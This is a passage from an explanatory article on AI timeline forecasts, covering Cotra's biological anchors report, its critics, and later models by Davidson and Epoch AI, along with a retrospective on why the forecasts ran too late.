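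The chance of avoiding derailment also rises as time passes, but slowly. If a 30% risk of derailment by war is spread evenly over 20 years, the remaining risk falls to about 26% after three and a half years without such a war. That would raise the product by only about a twentieth, so an update to the forecast should focus on the first five steps.

### Changing the structure while holding the inputs fixed

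In most of these disputes, the critics changed the steps and the numbers together, which makes it hard to tell how much the structure matters by itself. Another entry to the same contest isolated the effect of structure. Its author, who writes as Froolow and has built models in health economics, took the steps of a well-known model of AI risk, filled in their probabilities from a survey, and then changed the structure while keeping those probabilities fixed. The model estimated the chance of a catastrophe rather than when AI would arrive, but the test is still useful for timeline forecasts because few forecasters have run one like it on their own models.

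The original came from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which split the catastrophe into six steps, gave each a conditional probability, and multiplied them. Nate Soares objected in 2022 that this layout treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs every step to happen, when one could as easily list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and make disaster the default. If six steps each have an 80% chance, the product is 26%, which is the chance of catastrophe under the first layout and of survival under the second.

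Froolow objected that Carlsmith's chain ignores timing. It estimates the probability that every step toward an AI catastrophe happens, but leaves out the possibility that something else happens first. Researchers might solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, before an uncontrolled system does its damage, or a pandemic, a war or a lasting totalitarian government might intervene. So Froolow turned the chain into a simulation of which outcome would come first: catastrophe from out-of-control AI, alignment, or an unrelated catastrophe. The simulation ran thousands of times, drawing the time to each event from the same survey, which Froolow had conducted in 2022 among people who follow AI risk.

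In a companion essay, Froolow had varied the step probabilities using the method of Sandberg and colleagues, picking one survey answer at random for each step. For the structural test, Froolow instead fixed every step probability at its average, so that only the new structure could change the result. The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

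In the survey, the median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057 and the solution to alignment in 2060. A model that used only those medians would always have alignment solved slightly too late. But the answers varied widely, and about a fifth of respondents put alignment first. Drawing dates at random includes those cases, much as drawing Drake's factors at random includes their low values. When Froolow moved the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070, the longer wait roughly halved the risk.

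Adding time to the model required inputs that Carlsmith's version didn't need, including the survey dates and rates for other disasters, so Froolow held fixed only the inputs that the two versions share. The race also assumes, unrealistically, that researchers solve alignment all at once and that the risk then drops to zero. A partial or gradual solution would give a different number. Some of the missing three percentage points shifted to other catastrophes, so the total risk fell by less than three points.

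Froolow claimed only that the new model was better suited to a question with a date in it, not that it was better overall, and expected that someone who knew the subject well could find a structural change with twice the effect. Refining the survey's step probabilities could not have revealed Froolow's change, because Carlsmith's chain does not include a date.

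## The biological anchors report and its first critics, 2020–2022

Three years before Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied their ten probabilities, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, circulated a forecast that multiplied quantities. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated when a developer would first be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI model. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so Cotra used biological comparisons, or anchors, including the computation a human brain does, the total it does while a person grows up, and the total done over the course of the evolution that produced it.

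The calculation is the distance-over-speed formula from the first section, with a probability distribution for the distance. The chance that a transformative model is affordable by year Y is

$$P\big(C \times a(Y) \le s(Y) \times h(Y)\big)$$

where C is the number of operations that training would take with 2020 methods, and a(Y) is the fraction of C still needed after algorithmic progress. On the other side, s(Y) is the most that anyone would spend on one training run, and h(Y) is the number of operations a dollar buys. Cotra gave C a very wide distribution. For the other three she used single paths over time.

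### From a brain to a training run

Joe Carlsmith, then also at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that the brain does between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, summarizes the reasoning: the brain has about 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is roughly equivalent to one operation. Cotra took 10^15 as the central value and raised it to 10^16 because she thought AI designs of 2020 used computation less efficiently than brains do. She allowed for an error of about three orders of magnitude in either direction in that comparison. A supercomputer in Japan could already do 10^17 operations per second, so it was feasible to run such a model but not to train one.

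The cost of training depends on the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values that training sets. In existing neural networks each parameter did 1 to 100 operations whenever the network processed an input. Cotra thought that a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, to match the pace of human speech and reactions. At 10^16 operations per second, this implies between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. For simplicity she put the number of parameters a factor of 30 below the number of operations per second, which gives a central value of 3 × 10^14. The training computation is then

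$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here F is the number of operations per second of the model's experience, P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of training examples. H is the length of experience in each example. The exponent α is about 0.8, so doubling the parameters raises the number of examples by about 74%.

Because P rises and falls with F, an error in F produces an error in C almost twice as large, measured in orders of magnitude. If the model needs ten times as many operations per second as Cotra supposed, C grows by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 orders of magnitude. A simulation that drew F and P independently would have produced too narrow a range for C.

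Cotra said her biggest source of uncertainty was the horizon, H, which is the amount of experience a model needs before it gets one useful piece of feedback. She found every value from one second to several years plausible. The horizon is short for a model that predicts the next word, because it gets feedback on every word. But she suspected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and it might take months of experience to tell which of two models was the better learner. A shorter horizon might still be enough if human overseers rewarded behaviour that usually turns out well later, or if a model learned short steps of reasoning and combined them.

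One of her spreadsheets shows how much the compute needed for training depends on the mixture of skills. In it, training covers timescales from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the last. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8, so training takes about 150,000 times less compute in the second case.

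### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra split the range of horizons into three hypotheses, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and added three other hypotheses. She gave each one its own distribution for C and a weight equal to her probability that it best described the training run that would work with the least computation.

| Hypothesis | Basis | Median operations, 2020 methods | Weight |
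|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything that animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
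| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure starts from 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 operations. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", to get a median of 10^27. She then removed the part of every distribution that implied someone could already have built transformative AI. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, had used about 10^23 operations, so she ruled out anything below that and discounted values up to 10^27. This cut about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to 10^28.

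Cotra used the same kind of argument against the genome anchor. If that anchor were right, training a model to learn new video games as fast as people do would have cost only about $2 million, yet nobody had managed it despite various attempts. The evolution anchor was the least studied of the six. Its estimate assumes the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm. Cotra could think of ways for engineers to improve on evolution, but left them out as "an easy fudge" to offset computation she might have missed.

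The weighted total spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes his main criticism of its "ecumenical" approach to the anchors. The method of combining them matters a great deal. Suppose one anchor gives 10^31 and another 10^38, each with a standard deviation of three orders. If only one is right, an equal mixture has a standard deviation of 4.6 orders. If they are independent measurements of the same quantity, the right combination is centred on 3 × 10^34 with a standard deviation of only 2.1 orders. The mixture suits Cotra's anchors better, since a training run can't have both a short and a long horizon. But its weights are personal judgements, and a reader who rejects an anchor should drop it instead of letting it widen the total.

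### When someone could afford it

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, though recent halvings had taken three or four. For algorithms she started from a finding that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months. Progress on an unfamiliar problem would probably be slower, so she used two to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total gain at two to five orders of magnitude. Spending would reach $1 billion on one training run in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that by her own account she spent most of her time on C and relatively little on these three forecasts. (Effective compute later grew faster than she had assumed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.)

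A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon hypothesis starts in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10^17 operations and the largest known training run cost about $1 million, so that run used about 10^23 operations. The median requirement was 3 × 10^34 operations, or 11.5 orders of magnitude more. Under Cotra's projections, and with an American economy of $21 trillion in 2020, the gap closes in about 2044.

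| Input | Path | Ceiling | Orders gained by 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years | 1% of output, which grows 3% a year | 5.6 |
| Algorithms | Requirement halves every 2 years | 3 orders | 3.0 |
| Hardware | Price halves every 2.5 years | About 6 orders | 2.9 |

Cotra's own curves flatten gradually as they near their ceilings, which would make the date a few years later. The ceilings also make the date more sensitive to errors in the estimated requirement. Between 2025 and 2040 the three inputs together gain 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, so a requirement ten times higher delays the date by 2.4 years. In the simplified version, algorithmic progress and spending have both reached their limits by the early 2040s, and the same error then delays the date by 7.5 years. If hardware reaches its ceiling too, only economic growth remains, and a tenfold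 gain takes 78 years.

This accounts for much of the late tail in her results. The full model gave a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* reports that the evolution anchor reaches 50% only around 2090 and then stays there, mostly because of the assumed limits on progress. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in the "none of these" cases, so that category works as a gate.

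Cotra rounded the median to 2050 when she turned her estimates of affordability into a forecast of transformative AI, which is one reason later summaries give different years. She also published the model as a notebook and a spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own values, along with a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with the conservative settings, 18% with the best guesses and 45% with the aggressive ones. Cotra considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

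### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejected the whole approach. The essay is an imagined dialogue that begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had estimated that the brain does 10^13 operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. The fictional Moravec offers to widen his range by three orders of magnitude, or ten years either way, and Yudkowsky's character replies that Moravec is arguing about the wrong facts.

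Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind but left out the far larger amount needed to train one. No error bar on his brain estimate could have accounted for that missing step. Cotra included training in her model, but Yudkowsky thought her forecast had a similar omission. He thought whoever built AGI would probably use a method that her model did not describe, and quantities such as the number of parameters and training examples might have no counterpart in that method.

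Yudkowsky divided the problem into three factors: the computing power available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power each level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power, but Yudkowsky thought they knew almost nothing about the amount required, and that ignorance of any one factor was enough to invalidate the prediction. He also thought biology couldn't provide the missing estimate, because brains and AI systems use computation so differently. Similarly, the fact that a brain runs on about 20 watts doesn't imply that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

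Being unsure of the requirement by several orders of magnitude makes a forecast vague by years or decades, but it doesn't make the forecast invalid, and a vague forecast can still be useful. The comparison with watts is also less damaging to Cotra than to Moravec, because she used measurements of how much more data real neural networks need as they grow, whereas no such measurements connect a computer's power supply to its intelligence. Still, her central model had about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so she was extrapolating those measurements a long way.

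Yudkowsky's best evidence was historical. If better algorithms simply halve the computation needed every two or three years, researchers should have been able to match any 2021 deep learning result with 2006 methods and about fifty times the computing power. He thought this was plainly false, because newer methods had done things that older ones could not do at any realistic scale.

The replies to his essay, many of which Astral Codex Ten collects, partly bear this out. Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, used chess programs to compare progress in hardware and software. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so by that measure hardware had contributed more. But old programs could not reach the 2015 standard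 with any amount of computation, so software looks far more important if the target is modern play. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each algorithm has a range of scales over which more computation helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range.

If Xu was right, a single halving time can describe progress only as long as researchers keep finding new algorithms. Cotra's model assumes they will. In 2021 the long record of such discoveries was a fair reason to expect more, but it didn't guarantee the particular discovery that AGI might need.

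Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's dates were too late, because new methods would probably learn more like a child than like evolution and so need less computation. Alexander pointed out that this was a harder case to make. Moravec's forecast had been too early, and an unknown method might equally take decades to find or need more computation than deep learning. Yudkowsky's doubts about the model support a wider range of dates, but moving that range earlier requires his separate claim about more efficient learning.

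Another jibe was that Cotra's median, 32 years away, fitted Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every AI forecast puts strong AI 30 years away. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts, and the trend implied that a forecast made in 2020 would put strong AI more than 30 years away. After he dropped predictions later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the median was 25 years. These results are weak evidence for or against the law, and even a perfect fit would not identify a faulty input in Cotra's forecast.

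### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had already set out the main defence a few weeks earlier. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that people had raised and still found the method useful. A bound doesn't require developers to take the route in the model. If that route would work, then AI arrives when it becomes affordable or when some cheaper route succeeds, whichever is sooner:

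$$T = \min\left(T_{\text{modelled}},\ T_{\text{other}}\right)$$

AGI arrives at the earliest date any method allows, so an unforeseen method can bring that date forward but can't delay it. This answers the complaint that AGI would come by some other path. It also fits Yudkowsky's own expectation that new methods would be faster.

The bound holds only if the modelled route works at some affordable scale and no long stage follows once the computation is affordable. Yudkowsky denied the first condition. He expected the GPT design to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3 if someone scaled it up to the size of a brain. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably succeed, given decades of further work on methods and training environments. Language models had so far improved steadily as they grew, which supported Karnofsky's view, but no one had tested anything near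 the necessary size. Cotra herself gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon hypothesis or one needing less computation would work, but could see how someone might put it at about a third, which would make the bound much weaker.

The second condition is the unmodelled stage in series described in the first section. Collecting data, building training environments and testing for reliability could all take time. Cotra expected these delays to matter most in the near term, so she thought the model's early probabilities were too high. She thought its probabilities for later decades were too low, because someone would have had time to find a cheaper route.

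Cotra saw reasons to treat the result as an upper bound and others to treat it as a lower one, so she settled on a central estimate, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. The 2050 median therefore depends on her judgement that the omitted shortcuts and delays roughly cancel, which the model can't test because it includes neither. Karnofsky's defence supports a weaker claim, that the chance of transformative AI by 2052 is at least about 50% if both conditions hold. He accepted that the report offered no positive argument against people who expected AI sooner for unrelated reasons.

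### How much depends on hardware

The blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist argued, with some justification, that the report's elaborate model reduces to one assumption, that hardware will keep improving. Astral Codex Ten found it striking that four of the six anchors give dates within 20 years of 2050 despite very different estimates of C, and asked whether such different methods were converging on the truth. The dates are close mostly because all six anchors use nearly the same growth forecasts, and at 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, even a difference of ten orders of magnitude adds only 24 years. The agreement is therefore little evidence that any of the anchors is right.

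The claim is too strong if taken literally, though. In the medium-horizon example, hardware improvements close only a quarter of the gap, while increased spending closes about half. If hardware doesn't improve, or if spending stays at $1 million, the gap does not close this century. Without algorithmic progress, it closes around 2066 instead of 2044. The forecast therefore depends on both cheaper hardware and an enormous rise in spending. Hardware matters most for later dates, because in the simplified version it supplies about nine-tenths of the growth once spending and algorithmic progress have reached their ceilings.

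Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, argued that computation still deserved the most modelling effort because, over the history of AI, available computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. His argument supports building a forecast around computation, but it doesn't justify a particular rate of decline in hardware prices. If prices halve every 3.5 years, in line with the recent trend that Cotra set aside, the medium-horizon date moves from 2044 to 2052.

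### Fixed growth rates

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used fixed values for key rates. Her distribution of dates does come almost entirely from uncertainty about C. It would be nearly as wide if she had known nothing about future prices and had arbitrarily assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years.

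How much this omission matters depends on whether errors in the rates are correlated. Varying only the hardware halving time, from the 18 months in some versions of Moore's law to 3.5 years, moves the medium-horizon date from 2038 to 2052. If uncertainty about C gives the dates a standard deviation of 20 years, an independent standard deviation of 7 years from hardware raises the total only to 21. Correlated errors would widen the forecast considerably, and a world that invests heavily in AI would probably also have faster progress in chips and algorithms. The date is 2036 with 18-month hardware halvings and algorithms that improve at the image-recognition rate without a ceiling, and 2062 with 3.5-year halvings and a spending limit of 0.1% of output.

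Alexander's experiment with the spreadsheet seemed to suggest the opposite. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, cut the spending limit tenfold, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, slowed hardware progress, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But several of the changes moved the median in opposite directions, so the small net shift is not evidence that the model is insensitive to each one.

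A forecasting tournament held that same year provided a cleaner test. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's distribution for C but replaced her values for hardware prices, spending and algorithms with values inferred from predictions by superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The model's output changed substantially. Cotra had partly allowed for this with her alternative versions, and the same analysis suggests treating her earliest and latest plausible medians, 2040 and 2080, as roughly a 90% interval for the median. That interval covers much of the uncertainty that Hobbhahn found missing, but the headline probabilities, such as the 50% chance by 2052, do not include that uncertainty.

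## Adding research automation, and finding the input that was wrong, 2023–2026

Cotra's growth rates did not account for AI helping to build better AI. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy added that feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model still measures progress in effective compute, and the requirement still comes from Cotra's anchors. But as effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the research on algorithms and chips, which speeds up that growth.

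### How automation feeds back into growth

Davidson mainly wanted to know how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020 and counted a task as automatable if organisations could profitably hand it to AI after at most a year of adjustments. His best guess was that training AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^32 operations to reach 20% and 10^36 to reach 100%.

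That gap of four orders of magnitude is a rough compromise. Extrapolating from the link between brain size and IQ suggested about two orders. Davidson also considered the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took a training run about 300 times larger. He guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about five orders. He thought anything from one to eight orders was plausible.

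If AI automates a share x of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work. The research speeds up by at least that factor if AI keeps pace on its own tasks. It can speed up more if many copies of the AI work on them, but the tasks that only humans can do limit the gain. With Davidson's guess about how tight that limit is,

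$$\frac{1}{1-x} \;\le\; \text{speed-up} \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

Automating half the tasks would therefore make research two to eight times as fast. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, estimates that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make that research about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast.

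A rough calculation shows what this does to the wait. Suppose the automated share rises evenly from 20% to 100% as effective compute crosses a gap of G orders of magnitude. Growth at each point is the unassisted rate g multiplied by the minimum speed-up, 1/(1 − x). Adding up the time spent on each stretch y of the gap gives

$$T = \int_0^G \frac{1 - x(y)}{g}\,dy = 0.4\,\frac{G}{g}$$

The feedback cuts the time by a factor of 2.5. With his best-guess inputs, Davidson's simulation produced the same factor, shortening the crossing from about 12 years to about 5. The match is partly luck, because his simulation also includes limited supplies of equipment, diminishing returns to research and a surge of investment once AI can automate about 6% of tasks.

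In Davidson's main results, the median date for full automation of cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gave for Cotra's model. Davidson had changed several things at once, although Astral Codex Ten credits the whole shift to the new feedback. He estimated that help from AI before full automation brought the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending by about two. Letting a smaller model think for longer, as a substitute for training a larger one, brought his best-guess date forward by about five more. Other changes made the date later, and he raised the training requirement by one order of magnitude because his milestone was harder than Cotra's.

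The feedback also made the date less sensitive to the requirement. When Davidson raised the requirement from 10^33 to 10^39 operations, the date in Cotra's model moved 19 years, from 2043 to 2062. In his own it moved only 12, from 2038 to 2050. Partly automated research becomes possible well before full automation, and it helps to close whatever gap is left. (He also assumed a wider gap between 20% and 100% when the requirement was higher, which strengthened this effect.)

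For a fixed final requirement, a wider gap makes full automation arrive earlier, because AI reaches 20% sooner and so starts to help earlier. Davidson found that shortening the passage from 20% to 100% by two years delayed full automation by three. Other things being equal, a forecaster who expects that passage to be quick should therefore expect full automation later.

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, correlated so that fast growth of investment in one part of AI usually came with fast growth in the others. The chance of full automation was 10% by mid-2029, 50% by 2043 and 80% by 2070. When he replaced Cotra's requirements with a distribution centred on 10^31 operations, about five orders of magnitude lower, the median moved from 2043 to 2033.

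### Judging AI by its writing

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, replaced the biological anchors with measurements of language models. It assumes that a model can do science as well as a scientist if expert judges cannot tell its scientific writing from a scientist's over the length of a typical paper. As models improve, a judge has to read more text to spot the difference. The approach uses the Chinchilla scaling law to estimate how much more. This law is a formula DeepMind fitted to results from over 400 language models, and it relates a model's size and training data to its errors in predicting text.

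The scaling law gives the amount of text that a perfect judge would need. Human judges need more, so the Direct Approach includes a slowdown factor, with an 80% interval from 6.6 to 433. Nobody had measured this factor, although Epoch AI proposed an experiment to do so.

In May 2024, *Now THIS is forecasting*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, tested how much these choices matter. It changed the slowdown factor and the length of text in Epoch AI's interactive model one at a time, using values the group did not consider wildly implausible.

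| Setting | Median date for transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Defaults at the time | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| Ten times as much text before a judge can tell | 2057 |

A tenfold change in the length of text moves the date by 24 years because the scaling law magnifies it. The text that a perfect judge needs is inversely proportional to the avoidable part of the model's prediction error. With DeepMind's published exponents, 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, and the best balance between the two, that part of the error shrinks with training computation C as

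$$C^{-\frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.34 + 0.28}} \approx C^{-0.15}$$

Fooling the judge for ten times as long therefore takes about 10^6.5, or three million, times as much computation. A tenfold change in the slowdown factor changes the requirement by the same amount. A user who saw only that each input was uncertain by a factor of ten or a hundred could easily miss how much these inputs affect the requirement.

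Changes in the other direction moved the date much less, and the earliest median Convergence Analysis obtained was 2025. The model excludes requirements that developers have already met without producing transformative AI, so an early median cannot move much earlier. This asymmetry can result from the forecast's starting point, and does not show that errors in one direction are more likely.

In April 2024 Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that DeepMind's scaling law did not fit it. DeepMind's error bars were also far too narrow. Error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 data points, and DeepMind probably had about 400. Convergence Analysis put the corrected scaling law into a separate version of the Direct Approach, which lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 operations and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

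With DeepMind's original formula, that version gave 2054 and the interactive one gave 2033. Convergence Analysis suspected that the two versions used different estimates for the judges and built the distribution of requirements differently. The 21-year difference is nearly as large as the effect of requiring ten times as much text, so the method's median deserves little weight. Epoch AI presented the method as a framework for thinking about timelines and advised against relying on any particular date from it.

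### Investment that responds to AI

Davidson set the growth of investment by hand, with one rate before investors recognised AI's potential and another afterwards. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, makes investment depend on AI's effect on the economy.

*GATE* has three linked parts. Spending on chips and research produces effective compute, which society divides between training AI and running it. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and running more copies gets more of each automated task done. A standard model of economic growth then calculates the output from this work, and part of that output pays for more chips and research. As in Davidson's model, AI speeds up its own development, but here the feedback runs through the whole economy.

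In *GATE*, an imaginary planner decides how much society saves and invests to maximise people's consumption over time. By default, this planner foresees the whole future correctly. Actual investors lack this foresight, and companies capture only part of the benefit of the research they pay for, so *GATE* has two optional additions. One makes the planner uncertain about how much computation is needed for automation and lets it learn from results. The other makes the planner undervalue research. According to *GATE*, uncertainty about returns should moderate both investment and automation.

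Users can also change the returns to research, the cost of expanding chip production quickly, the limits on hardware efficiency and the computation needed for full automation. They can choose between two extreme assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over: all of them move smoothly to the remaining tasks, or all of them leave the workforce for good. Comparing runs with an option on and off checks structural uncertainty, which the usual sensitivity analysis of parameters does not do. For instance, a user can see how much a forecast depends on investors' foresight without assigning a probability to it.

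But every combination of options measures AI progress by effective compute. *GATE* leaves out the supply and quality of data, and treats algorithmic progress as a single multiplier that is the same at every scale of computation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that Davidson's model and *GATE* both use the biological anchors report's method to estimate the training requirement. Similar dates from the report and the two models would therefore not be three independent pieces of evidence about how much computation AGI needs.

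### The growth that forecasters missed

In 2025, with several years of measurements available, John Crox published a report card comparing Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's estimates of actual growth. Scott Alexander used it in a February 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report. By then, most AGI forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Alexander wanted to know why Cotra's median had been so much later.

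The Astral Codex Ten retrospective attributes most of the error to the forecasts' assumptions about algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew by 200% a year, or threefold. The table compares Epoch AI's figures with the growth rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025.

| Yearly growth factor | Forecast | Observed |
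|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training run | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Alexander writes that the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. This is probably a mistake, since 3.6 is also the observed yearly growth factor for computation alone, without gains from algorithms.

A fixed gap of 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the distance Alexander has in mind, illustrates the effect on dates. Growth of 10.7 times a year closes the gap in 11.7 years, growth of 3.6 times in 21.6 years, and growth of 2.4 times in about 31. Counting from 2020, the slowest rate gives 2051, close to Cotra's median of 2052, and the fastest gives late 2031. The match with Cotra's date is partly a coincidence, because the real models also include a range of requirements, an early jump in spending, ceilings on growth and, in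 Davidson's case, feedback.

Alexander concluded that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. The simplified sum supports this, as that correction cuts the wait from 31 years to 16. But correcting only the growth of computation cuts it to 18, so the sum does not show that algorithms were the one serious error. Alexander thought the forecasts of spending and hardware prices had been fairly good. Both forecasters had ignored the further growth that came from companies letting each training run last longer.

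#### Where the 30% came from

Cotra started from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the training computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months. The study compared six models released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed about 1/44 of the computation the oldest did, which means efficiency grew by 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers could not aim at it directly, as they could at a fixed test score, and because it might need progress on several separate problems at once. She said this adjustment left massive room for judgement and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

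Undoing her adjustment removes less than half of the error. With growth of 68%, the simplified sum gives a wait of 24 years, which would have put AGI in 2044. Most of the remaining error came from using image recognition as a guide to AI in general. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with task difficulty. Researchers had already found most of the easy gains in matching a 2012 image-recognition score, while there was much more room for improvement at the frontier.

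The observed figure is itself uncertain. Ho's central estimate in February 2026 was that efficiency grows tenfold a year, more than three times Epoch AI's earlier figure. If that is right, the gap of 12 orders of magnitude would close in less than eight years.

#### What the rerun changed

With Crox's updated inputs, Davidson's model predicted full automation around 2030. Correcting the growth rates, which Alexander presents as the reason for this result, moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox had also lowered the requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, almost four orders of magnitude, reasoning that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

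The second change rests on much weaker evidence than the first. Crox thought the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and inferring a requirement from that share depends on Davidson's guess about how much further AI must go to reach 100%. The rerun shows that Davidson's model can produce a date of 2030 with inputs that seemed reasonable in 2025, but not that one wrong growth rate explains the whole difference.

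#### Why the strange anchors hardly mattered

Critics had focused much of their effort on the more exotic anchors, such as the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. Alexander found that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's estimates. Cotra gave this medium-horizon hypothesis 30% of the weight, with 35% going to hypotheses with lower median requirements and 35% to those with higher ones. Removing equal weight from both sides leaves the median about where it was.

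The extremes do affect the tails of the forecast. Much of Cotra's 10% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031 came from the low anchors, and this is now the part of her forecast closest to current expectations. Without them, her median would have been almost the same, but she would have been more confident in it.

Alexander thinks Cotra's short, medium and long horizons may all have been wrong by a factor of ten or more, but each factor of ten moves her forecast by less than three years.

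#### Whether the structure was sound

Yudkowsky had expected new methods that nobody could describe as more effective compute. Alexander thought that none had appeared by February 2026, and that effective compute had remained a useful measure of progress. The main surprise was that time horizons rose faster from about 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation while answering. Cotra had not modelled this, though Davidson had partly done so by allowing for a smaller model to think longer. Alexander judged the effect too small to explain much of an error spanning many orders of magnitude.

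Yudkowsky was nevertheless right that Cotra's dates were too late. He had argued that AGI would come early, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better. According to Alexander, deep learning turned out to be the quick route. Nostalgebraist was wrong to single out hardware, but right that an elaborate model could depend on one or two poorly researched numbers. Nostalgebraist had also mentioned algorithmic progress as another example.

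### Would a sensitivity analysis have found the error?

Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis would plausibly have identified algorithmic progress as crucial if Cotra had given it a distribution instead of a fixed path. This is reasonable, but the result of such an analysis depends on the range the forecaster gives each input.

Evidence available in 2020 included Christiano's summary of an older study of six areas of computing, which put halving times between 13 and 36 months. The image-recognition result and a similar 13-month result for optimisation software both fell within that range. The observed threefold growth a year is equivalent to a halving every 7.6 months, much faster than any of these. The next table varies one input at a time in the 12-order example and keeps the others at Cotra's values.

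| Input | Range | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, from the 2020 evidence | Halving every 36 to 13 months | 32 to 22 years |
| Algorithms, extended to the observed rate | Halving every 36 to 7.6 months | 32 to 16 years |
| Training requirement | 8 to 15 orders above the largest run in 2020 | 21 to 39 years |

Varying the requirement from the median of Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis to the median of her long-horizon one moves the date by 18 years, while the 2020 range for algorithms moves it by 10. An analysis in 2020 would therefore have ranked algorithmic progress as important, but less so than the requirement, on which Cotra had already spent most of her time. The two would have looked comparable only if the range for algorithms had included the unprecedented rate.

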